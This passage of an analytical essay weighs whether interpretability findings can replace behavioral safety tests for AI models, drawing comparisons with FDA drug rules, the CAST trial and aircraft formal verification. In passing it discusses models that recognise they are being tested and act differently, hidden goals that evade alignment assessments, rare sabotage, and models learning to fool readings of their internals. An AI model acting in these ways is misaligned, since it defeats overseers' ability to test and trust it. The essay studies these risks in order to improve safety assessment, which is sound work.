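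METR did ask about the model's design and training. Among other things, it wanted Anthropic to confirm that the model did not perform unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens, which would let it reason without showing that reasoning in its output. METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such facts are much easier to establish than a mechanistic explanation, and in this case they changed how far readers could trust the tests.

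### Several person-weeks of interpretability

By February 2026, Anthropic had begun to use evidence from model internals in its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.6 very probably has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across contexts. The argument combines expectations based on earlier models and training, an alignment assessment that found no such goals, and evidence that the model couldn't have hidden them from that assessment. Anthropic considers none of these sufficient on its own.

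The company says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying a model in isolation. It compares this with neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive.

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks this would probably, though not certainly, have caught misaligned goals that are active in a broad variety of contexts. It doesn't think the work would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers didn't study. Anthropic gives no detection rates, but suppose the investigation would catch a broad goal 80% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time, with no false alarms. If an assessor initially gave each goal a 10% chance of being present, finding nothing would lower that to 2.2% for the broad goal and 8.2% for the narrow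 one.

The assistant's rare disclosures to strangers would be more like the narrow kind. Such an investigation would therefore add little to the company's case for a limit of 1 in 10,000, even if it gave good evidence that the assistant had no general plan to leak data.

Anthropic also used model internals within the tests. Researchers suppressed features that could lead the model to believe it was being tested, and ran most of the evaluations on which the argument depended with and without this intervention. Running many scenarios twice adds to the testing, but it may be worthwhile. If the model behaves well in both versions, its good behavior is less likely to depend on recognizing the test, although the researchers may not have suppressed that recognition completely.

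In February, most of Anthropic's automated evaluations of AI research ability lost their value because Opus 4.6 had reached the top scores on them, not because a mechanistic explanation had made them unnecessary. They could no longer rule out dangerous capability, and Anthropic expected to drop them. Instead, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members who had used the model. None of them believed that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

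### A more capable model with a weaker precedent

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the capability gap between this model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. Zhao and colleagues' calculations for updated self-driving cars support the same caution. The pilot report's reasoning implies that evidence from internals should now have mattered more.

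The update says that Anthropic takes some reassurance from a "limited amount" of interpretability work on its recent models. But nearly the same sentence appears in the February report, and the work supports the belief that earlier models had no hidden goals. It is therefore indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, because it strengthens the comparison with those earlier models. Anthropic was relying on that comparison less than before.

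Researchers used model internals more directly to address evaluation awareness. When they suppressed the model's representations of being tested, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application developer. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The intervention helped researchers interpret the test results by suggesting which ones depended on the model believing it was being tested.

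Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that this method would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when a situation seems real, and that it hadn't applied the method in its most realistic test environments. Its main safeguard was data from real use inside the company, where the model wasn't being tested. Anthropic still needed tests because such data may lack the strange or extreme situations in which some failures appear.

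The update also roughly defines how widespread misalignment is in a model as the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computations, judged by someone with "perfect interpretability". Anthropic would like to measure this share, but has to estimate it from behavior. Even with perfect interpretability, people might disagree about which computations count as misaligned.

### Later reports and the missing numbers

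In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. The report also disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

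Such ratings are too coarse to show whether several weeks of interpretability work halved the estimated risk or hardly changed it. In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed assessment gave "very low". In the pilot report, Anthropic said that it didn't understand the pathways to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. Without one, it can't calculate how many tests an explanation should replace.

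A more explicit calculation may be coming. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) says that the August report treats misalignment more formally than it treats automated research or chemical and biological weapons. A formal model would at least give internal evidence a definite place in the argument, so critics could vary its weight and see how the conclusion changes.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals to estimate how often recognizing a test had affected the model's choices. If anything, a high estimate calls for more or better tests, because it makes the clean results a developer already has weaker evidence of safety.

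Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming also gave little weight to model internals, and outside critics faulted its reliance on behavioral tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents a broader criticism from specialists in safety assurance, the field that reviews safety cases for systems such as aircraft and reactors. It finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed the field's methods. It also appraises research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, and reworks earlier sketches into a safety case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. It criticizes how the arguments are built, which a better reading of a model's activations wouldn't fix.

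### What the law asks for

Anthropic's February risk report says that it may meet some regulatory requirements but isn't designed to cover them all. It adds that the company deals separately with laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't specify how many tests are required or reduce the requirements for providers who can explain how a model works.

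The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives examples of suitable evaluation methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, model organisms and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Most of these judge behavior. Since they are only examples, a company could also submit evidence from internals, but the code doesn't specify how many behavioral tests such evidence could replace. Mahale's proposed standard for filing interpretability claims would restrict what companies may submit, but it wouldn't specify that number either.

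The code does allow less testing in one situation. A company can skip the independent evaluators it would normally need for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of the relevant abilities, and the company must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. As in Anthropic's pilot report, the argument relies on the model's resemblance to an earlier one. A company would still have to run the benchmarks, but it could try to support the resemblance with a mechanistic explanation, for instance by showing that the same ownership check protects customers' data in both versions of its assistant.

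## When have medicine and aviation let a mechanism stand in for tests?

The EU's rules for AI don't specify how many tests an explanation can replace. American drug policy and the rules for aircraft software both allow less testing when it's known how something works, but only under strict conditions. A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s shows why those conditions matter.

### Therapies for a handful of patients

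To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence that the drug works. Traditionally this meant two well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own. But some genetic diseases have too few patients for even one randomized trial, and developers may design a gene-editing therapy for a single person's mutation.

Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, proposed a way to approve such therapies. At the time, Makary led the agency and Prasad led its center for biological products. The agency followed in February 2026 with a draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). A law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), lists five conditions that a sponsor (the organization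 seeking approval) must meet:

1. The sponsor identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality with a clear link to the disease.
2. The therapy targets that abnormality or a step close to it in the disease process.
3. Researchers know well how the disease develops in untreated patients.
4. Measurements confirm that the therapy reached and changed its target.
5. Patients' health or the course of their disease improves.

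A sponsor who meets these conditions can skip the randomized control group and the usual series of trials. The FDA expects the first study in humans to provide the main evidence for approval. That study can compare each patient's condition before and after treatment, using records of untreated patients to judge what would have happened without it.

The third condition matters a great deal because a few recoveries are strong evidence only if untreated patients rarely improve. Suppose three patients receive the therapy and all three improve. If 1 in 100 untreated patients improves, the chance that all three would have improved without the therapy is one in a million. If 1 in 5 improves, the chance is 1 in 125, and the same three recoveries are much weaker evidence.

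The legal standard is the same as for any other drug. The sponsor still needs one adequate and well-controlled clinical study plus confirmatory evidence, which can include mechanistic data. The sponsor also needs laboratory studies and a validated manufacturing process. Because of the fifth condition, even a well-understood mechanism is never enough by itself.

A convincing mechanism also provides little evidence about side effects. If ten patients take a therapy and none has a serious side effect, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such effects is still about 26%. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA will probably require sponsors to collect more safety data after approval.

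FDA's second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October and applies the same distinction to whole families of therapies. According to a trade association's summary, MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a developer would define in advance which components may vary, such as the guide molecule that directs the editor to a patient's mutation. After the first approval, the developer could add variants within those limits without a new clinical trial for each, if the existing evidence supports this. The shared mechanism can therefore replace tests of the intended effect, but the developer would still have to assess the risk of unintended edits for every combination of guide and editor.

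The company's claim about its assistant is mostly about unintended effects. Knowing how the ownership check works might justify fewer tests of requests the check is meant to refuse but not, by the logic of the October draft, fewer tests for disclosures that bypass it.

### Objections to the framework

The February guidance is a non-binding draft, and the FDA took comments on it until April 27. Holly Fernandez Lynch, Steven Joffe and other specialists support it for therapies that treat one or a few patients. But in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they object that officials have publicly suggested using it for common diseases too, and they don't want the agency to lower its standards inappropriately. Their worry seems fair, since a common disease usually has enough patients for a randomized trial. The industry groups PhRMA and BIO instead suggested extending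 the framework beyond rare diseases, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*.

Other critics find the conditions too strict. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that patient groups told the agency that requiring a well-characterized natural history (the course of the untreated disease) could exclude many rare diseases. ISPE (2026), a society of epidemiologists, complained that the draft assumes natural history data exist.

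It is also unclear how the FDA will apply its policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that within the past year the agency declined to approve several novel therapies that relied on this kind of evidence, and asked for randomized trials instead. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in October the agency announced a broader plan to make reviews of rare-disease drugs more flexible. It is too early to judge the framework by patient outcomes.

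### One trial instead of two

The FDA is also changing how it treats mechanisms in ordinary drug development. Since 1997 it has been legally able to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and about half of the drugs it approved in 2025 relied on one large late-stage trial. In February 2026, Makary and Prasad declared one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default for all drugs. The agency may still require a second trial in some cases, including when a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action".

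In June the FDA followed with *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft that describes two ways to show effectiveness with one trial. A sponsor can combine an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the agency generally expects to come from related trials. Or it can combine a highly persuasive trial with early-phase evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism and dose. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) adds that the weaker or more indirect the confirmatory evidence, the more persuasive the trial must be. So mechanistic data can replace the second trial, but the first trial then has to meet a higher standard.

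The June draft also links the required statistical significance to the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. The usual threshold allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If an effective drug has a 90% chance of passing the same trial, a positive result is 36 times as likely from an effective drug as from a useless one. Bayes' theorem then gives these figures:

| Chance that the drug works, before any trial | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
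|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

For a drug that starts at 10%, mechanistic evidence can fully replace the second trial only if it raises the chance that the drug works to 80%. That is a lot to ask of laboratory data. (Conservative Bayesian inference would ask for more still.)

The threshold could also move. For one trial to raise the probability that a drug works to 97.3%, a drug that starts at 10% would need a threshold of about 0.3% instead of 2.5%, while one that starts at 80% could pass with a threshold of 10%. The draft allows adjustment in both directions but is not final. Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) gives September 22 as the deadline for comments.

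In these figures, the mechanism and the trial count as separate evidence. If a theory about the disease also determines what the trial measures, an error in the theory can undermine both. The June draft reduces this risk by giving preference to trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. Trials can also measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result expected to predict those outcomes, but sponsors have to justify the link scientifically, and cardiologists had already found that surrogates can be very misleading.

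### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, early heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes how, by the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. They reasoned that because the beats precede fatal rhythms, suppressing them should prevent deaths.

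Earlier studies of whether the drugs saved lives were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough. Twenty-seven centers began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which.

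Before this assignment, every patient took the drugs openly. Only those whose irregular beats fell by 80–90% on at least one drug could continue, as 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* explains. The investigators had therefore confirmed that the drug did what the theory required in each patient who continued. If the theory was right, these patients should have benefited more than most.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying.

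| Outcome after an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Deaths from shock after another heart attack | 1.5% | 0.4% |

(The counts come from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* and the percentages from Wiki Journal Club.)

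The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the entry criteria to enroll patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

The theory was right that premature beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them, but wrong that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. If the beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference. Deaths rose, so the drugs must also have done harm in some way the theory left out. Echt and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths were still unknown.

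The milder outcomes (fainting, heart failure, nonfatal arrhythmias and repeat heart attacks) were equally common in both groups. So a forecast based on near misses, like the one Jones and colleagues make for language models, would have missed the danger.

A comparison with past patients might have missed the harm too. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a low rate compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. If the investigators had given everyone a drug and compared them with an earlier group in which 8% had died, the drugs would have looked harmless. For this reason, the FDA's June draft accepts outside comparison groups only under several conditions, including that the two groups are very similar and that the effect is too large for bias to explain fully.

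The heart drugs would easily have met the plausible mechanism framework's fourth condition, since measurements confirmed the effect on the target in every patient, but they would have failed the fifth. A regulator who dropped the fifth condition because the other evidence was so good would have approved drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

### Proofs in place of tests for aircraft software

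Aviation regulators allow a more direct substitute for tests. Software on commercial aircraft must meet the DO-178 standard, which requires developers to check the program against each of its requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that, since the standard's 1992 version, nobody had attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements incorrectly. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on these checks as on the rest of development.

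The next version, issued in late 2011, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers replace some tests with a mathematical analysis of the program. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011), the supplement applies only when developers make this substitution, and the result must be at least as good as the conventional approach.

For example, suppose a small function takes two sensor readings and must never command a wing flap to move beyond 20 degrees. If each reading can take about 4 billion values, there are some 18 billion billion combinations. A proof covers all of them, whereas tests can cover only a tiny fraction.

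Airbus uses such proofs for parts of the critical software on its A380 and A350 airliners and A400M military transport. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a logical statement about a function's inputs and outputs. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the statement. These proofs have replaced some of the unit tests, which check each function separately.

### What a proof has to show

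A developer gets this credit for a proof only if they can also defend the method behind it. First, the method must be sound. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes DO-333's definition of a sound method as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". Such a method can't approve a faulty function, though it may fail to prove some properties that are true.

The developer must then justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If the tool analyzes the source code, the developer must also show that the result still holds for the compiled program the computer runs. Airbus does this by checking the compiler's output.

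Tests also have a side benefit that a proof lacks. If a part of the program never runs during testing, engineers can see that the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or that the code has no purpose. DO-333 therefore has four substitute goals:

| Goal | How Airbus meets it |
|---|---|
| Cover every requirement | Prove each one and verify every assumption |
| Find incomplete requirements | Check that they specify each output for every possible input |
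| Find unintended links between inputs and outputs | Compare the data the code uses with the design |
| Find code that serves no requirement | Have people review the code for parts that can never run |

The last goal needs human reviewers because no practical tool can find all such code without raising too many false alarms.

Airbus still runs many tests. Because it states the high-level requirements in ordinary language, it tests whether the parts work together, including their timing and their interaction with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot point out that errors in aircraft in service tend to come from the requirements, not the code, and no proof can find every missing requirement. The fuel failure on the Airbus A340 seems to have been a requirements error, since the warning computer discarded the alarm as programmed.

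The aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault-Aviation both found formal verification cost-effective, mainly because engineers can repeat it with little effort when the software changes. At Dassault, an expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, which saved roughly a month of work on every release. However, Dassault's analysis replaced manual reviews rather than tests, so only Airbus provides a direct example of proof in place of tests.

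The article does not compare how many faults each method missed, and its lead authors work for Dassault and for a company that makes proof tools. NASA expected developers to need more help, and commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write the examples in its *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### How well independent evidence supports the mechanism

The sponsor of a gene-editing therapy needs evidence that the mutation causes the disease. Researchers can often get this evidence before the therapy exists, by studying patients unconnected to the sponsor's trial. Aircraft engineers are in an even better position because they write both the requirements and the code. A proof tool then checks the code against the requirements, and the result doesn't depend on whether the engineers find the explanation convincing.

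Nobody designed the mechanism that the company's assistant uses to protect customers' data, so researchers have to infer it from the trained network, often using the same kinds of requests that serve as tests. A compact proof would come closest to DO-333's standard, but researchers have produced such proofs only for tiny networks.

Most other interpretability evidence is closer to what cardiologists had before CAST, when they knew that drugs suppressed premature beats but not whether the drugs prevented deaths. A researcher who suppresses a "deception" feature and sees fewer lies in a set of test conversations has confirmed that the intervention affects those conversations, but not that it prevents the harm in the safety claim.

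AI researchers can at least investigate that question more freely. They can run the same model on the same request thousands of times, with and without an intervention, whereas cardiologists could not restart a patient's heart attack and try a different drug. This makes individual causal links much easier to check in a model than in a patient, but it doesn't give researchers a list of all the links.

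### How stable the system is

Patients' biology varies, but a gene's basic role is the same in next year's patients. Developers of gene-editing therapies also have to keep changes within limits they set in advance. Under the October draft, they would need the FDA's approval to widen those limits, and a change that introduces major new risks might require a new application.

Aircraft software changes only when somebody releases a new version, and engineers can then rerun the proof. At Dassault, the people who check the software can rerun it themselves, but they may need the expert's help again if the algorithm changes substantially.

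AI companies can freeze a model's weights too, so a single version of the assistant is as fixed as a flight-control program. But retraining it to make the next version can change the details of a mechanism while preserving its outline, and there is no agreed way to tell which changes leave an explanation valid. If the company wanted rules like those for gene editing, it would first have to show that some limited kind of retraining never affects the ownership check.

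The assistant's surroundings also change more than an aircraft's. A flight-control function receives numbers within known ranges, but customers can type anything to the assistant, and the company may connect it to new programs every month. Unlike a gene or a flight-control function, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### How quickly errors come to light

Crashes are hard to miss, and investigators look for their causes. Harm from the heart drugs was much harder to see, because some heart attack survivors die whatever their treatment. A doctor with 20 patients on flecainide might have seen two die within a year instead of one, and would have had no reason to suspect the drug. Even in CAST, which was designed to count deaths, 22 months passed between the first enrollment and the decision to stop two of the drugs.

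Disclosures by the assistant could go unnoticed for longer, but the company can look for them and get feedback faster than all but a few drug makers. If staff check 1,000 random replies a day and recognize every disclosure, they will find about one every ten days when the assistant discloses data at the permitted rate of once in 10,000 requests. At ten times that rate, they would find about one a day.

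This works for failures that are frequent and easy to recognize in a single reply. If a model sabotaged its developer's work once in 10 million requests, the same staff would have to check replies for about 27 years to expect to find one example.

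## What happens when a wrong explanation is believed?

If a failure is too rare or too subtle for staff to catch in live replies, a company can use a mistaken explanation to justify light testing for years. The fault-freeness model shows how far such a mistake can understate the failure probability. Suppose the company's assessor assigns P = 0.99 based on the explanation of the ownership check, runs 37 tests without a failure, and reports an expected failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The table shows what the assessor should have reported if the evidence justified only a lower P.

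| P that the evidence justified | Worst-case expected failure probability after 37 clean tests | Expected disclosures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 950 | 1,050 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 135 | 7,400 |

With P = 0.5, the true worst-case figure is about 75 times the reported one, and the target requires 2,785 tests, about 75 times as many as the assessor ran. After 30,000 clean tests, the worst-case figure for P = 0.5 would have been about 1 in 108,000, well within the target. Overestimating P is therefore harmful mainly because it leads the assessor to stop testing too early.

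Stopping testing early also makes the mistake harder to detect. An assistant that discloses data once in 1,000 requests has a 96% chance of passing 37 tests, but a 6% chance of passing 2,785. Under the 95% standard, an assessor who believes P = 0.99 runs no tests, so there are no test results to correct the belief before release.

The worst case, in the last row, is a 22% chance that the assistant discloses data about once in 30 requests. For this assistant, staff who check 1,000 live replies a day would catch the problem quickly, because they would find more than 30 disclosures on the first day. These checks would not protect as well against a failure that is hard to recognize, or one that does irreversible harm the first time it happens.

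An assessor can allow for the chance that they misjudged P. If there is a 10% chance that P should be only 0.5, and otherwise it should be 0.99, the right value is the weighted average, about 0.94. That requires roughly 230 tests instead of 37. Experiments on how people judge explanations suggest that 10% may be too low.

### Feeling that one understands a mechanism

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overrate their understanding of how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants first rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain an item. The overestimate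 was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully account for it.

Later work complicates this result by suggesting that trying to explain something may lower people's confidence in general, instead of only showing them particular gaps. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes, estimated from the reported test statistic, but ratings of the other five fell too. In further experiments, people who tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms.

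Some of the drop may also come from asking the same question twice. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson mentions regression to the mean as another possible cause, since people who happen to give an unusually high first rating will tend to give a lower second one. Meyers and colleagues had a control group copy out a text instead of writing an explanation. Wilson notes that this group's ratings also fell, but significantly less than those of people who wrote explanations.

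People can also feel that they understand something because others do. In work that Wilson reviews, participants claimed to understand invented phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. A regulator who reads that a developer's researchers have explained the ownership check could likewise overestimate their own understanding of it.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found the illusion of understanding in expert as well as novice adults, and the philosophical paper *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may affect scientific work too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as people get more of their answers from AI, because they may mistake shallow answers for deep ones. This prediction is based on argument rather than experiment,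 but it could apply to interpretability, where researchers already use language models to write descriptions of features.

### Irrelevant detail

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant technical detail makes an explanation more convincing. Participants read descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or one that merely restated the finding. Some versions included an irrelevant sentence about the brain. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, and the bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. The irrelevant sentence was that brain scans traced the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

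All three groups in the study (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.

A follow-up, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that added length alone did not explain the effect. When 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation directly, they generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

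Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people at six levels of expertise. They confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience mostly sways people with less expertise. In their fitted model, replacing a bad explanation with a good one doubled the odds of a higher rating, and so did adding a sentence about the brain for someone whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. The extra sentence stopped raising ratings somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a PhD in neuroscience, and it lowered them among the most senior neuroscientists.

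The replication was only partial. Weisberg and colleagues had found that the irrelevant detail helped bad explanations in particular, but Väth and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of this. They had also planned for 1,000 participants. In a separate classroom exercise, 887 students rated explanations of a single finding. The irrelevant detail lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and hardly affected the bad one's.

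Väth and colleagues were more struck by how poorly people separated good explanations from bad. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave the good ones an average of 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20. Even some experts with years in academia gave two or three points to explanations that only restated the result.

Pictures seem to matter less than text. Michael (2013) combined ten new experiments with data from a well-known 2008 study of brain images and concluded that an image has little or no influence on whether readers agree with an article. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments that Väth and colleagues cite found a mild but highly significant effect of neuroscience information on laypeople. The more likely danger is therefore that readers who can't assess a technical explanation will trust it somewhat more because it is technical, not that a circuit diagram will overwhelm their judgment. Near the top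 of the scale, even a small undeserved increase in P can remove most of the tests.

### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people more like those who would judge the company's explanation. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted incomes from census data, along with one of two popular interpretability tools. One tool is a type of model simple enough to plot directly, and the other divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The researchers had planted flaws in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to them.

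| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| A 1994 model may not suit current data | 10 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features record the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Three job categories are really one | 1 of 11 |

The missing ages, for example, produced a visible spike in the predictions at age 38.

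Across the project, which included a survey of 197 data scientists, few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even though they had standard tutorials. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious about it. They did so even when Kaur and colleagues showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced participants were less inclined to. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available.

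All 11 people in the first study had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more flaws without one. The tools explain which inputs influenced a prediction, not which parts of a network produced it. None of the experiments, in psychology or data science, asked anyone to judge an explanation of a language model. Still, the survey closely resembles the decision of whether to release a model with an explanation attached.

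### Who produces the explanation and who can check it

The company that wants to release the assistant also pays for the explanation, chooses whether to publish it, and saves money if an assessor believes it. Under the 95% standard, raising P from 0.94 to 0.95 removes the need for the last 1,900 tests. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two values apart, so a company under time pressure can find a reason to prefer the higher one, quite possibly in good faith.

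Selective publication makes a weak explanation look strong. Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing a check. If researchers try one explanation and it passes, that is decent evidence. If they try 20 wrong ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If they report only that one, the evidence looks just as good. Mahale's thousands of defensible analyses of one small task suggest that researchers could easily find 20 candidates.

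An explanation that fits the evidence also gives people a reason to stop checking. If the company's testers see the assistant refuse a few dozen requests for addresses, and the researchers have a circuit that explains the refusals, more tests start to seem like a formality. Cardiologists also had a convincing explanation, until a trial that counted deaths overturned it.

Outsiders can correct such mistakes only if they can examine the evidence. Anyone who reads a behavioral test's transcript can judge whether the assistant disclosed an address. Checking a circuit requires the model's weights, suitable software and specialist training, and the few people with all three often work for the developers. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its pilot report, but they were about training rather than circuits. A reading of the model's internals may also become unreliable once training rewards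 readings that show no flaw, because the model can learn to produce them while keeping the flaw.

### When a sound explanation is ignored

An assessor can also trust an explanation too little. Suppose the explanation deserves P = 0.99 but the assessor assigns only 0.5. The company then runs about 2,750 unnecessary tests. For short chat requests, these take 46 minutes, which hardly matters. If the assistant works as an agent, and each test takes four hours with 100 running at once, they take between four and five days. Under the 95% standard, the company would run 29,400 unnecessary tests, which would take seven weeks at that rate.

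Those seven weeks of delay can cause harm if the new version is safer than the one customers are using. If the old assistant discloses data once in 1,000 requests and the new one never does, the delay causes about 49,000 disclosures at a million requests a day. But if the explanation justified only P = 0.5 and the company released the new assistant after 37 tests, the worst-case expectation would be 7,400 disclosures a day, compared with 1,000 from the old version. Which error is worse therefore depends on how dangerous the existing system is, how long the tests take, and how soon someone would notice a failure.

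Strigini and Povyakalo warn that deliberate pessimism avoids dangerous errors but may make a prediction useless. If assessors of AI systems give explanations no credit, developers also have less reason to pay people to look inside their models. Fewer people would then look for the failures that testers are least able to find, such as those of a model that behaves well only in tests.

### Safeguards and their costs

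Before setting P, an assessor could spend an afternoon writing out, step by step, how the mechanism prevents a disclosure and where it might not apply. The experiments suggest this would reduce unearned confidence, and Wilson found that part of the effect lasts a week. But the experiments measured how well people thought they understood, not whether they judged someone else's explanation more accurately. Since the loss of confidence spreads to unrelated subjects, the exercise might also make assessors doubt sound explanations.

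A regulator could also set a ceiling on P. With a ceiling of 0.9, the company needs at least 390 tests to meet the expected-value target. If the evidence justified only 0.5, the worst-case figure after those tests would be about 1 in 1,400. That is still seven times the target, but much lower than 1 in 135. The drawback is that an explanation that deserves 0.99 needs ten times as many tests as it should. Researchers would also gain nothing by improving an explanation beyond the ceiling, so the regulator should raise the ceiling as more explained models prove sound in use.

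Independent re-derivation means giving the model to a second team without telling it what the first team found. Suppose each team is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and two wrong teams give the same wrong account one time in ten. If the teams agree, their account is 99.4% likely to be right. But if there is also a 5% chance that shared software or assumptions lead both teams to the same wrong account, the figure falls to about 92%. So the second team should use different methods, though this makes it harder to decide whether two differently worded accounts agree. Re-derivation also at least doubles the research cost and requires the developer to share the model's weights, and sometimes a sound explanation will be rejected because the second team made a mistake.

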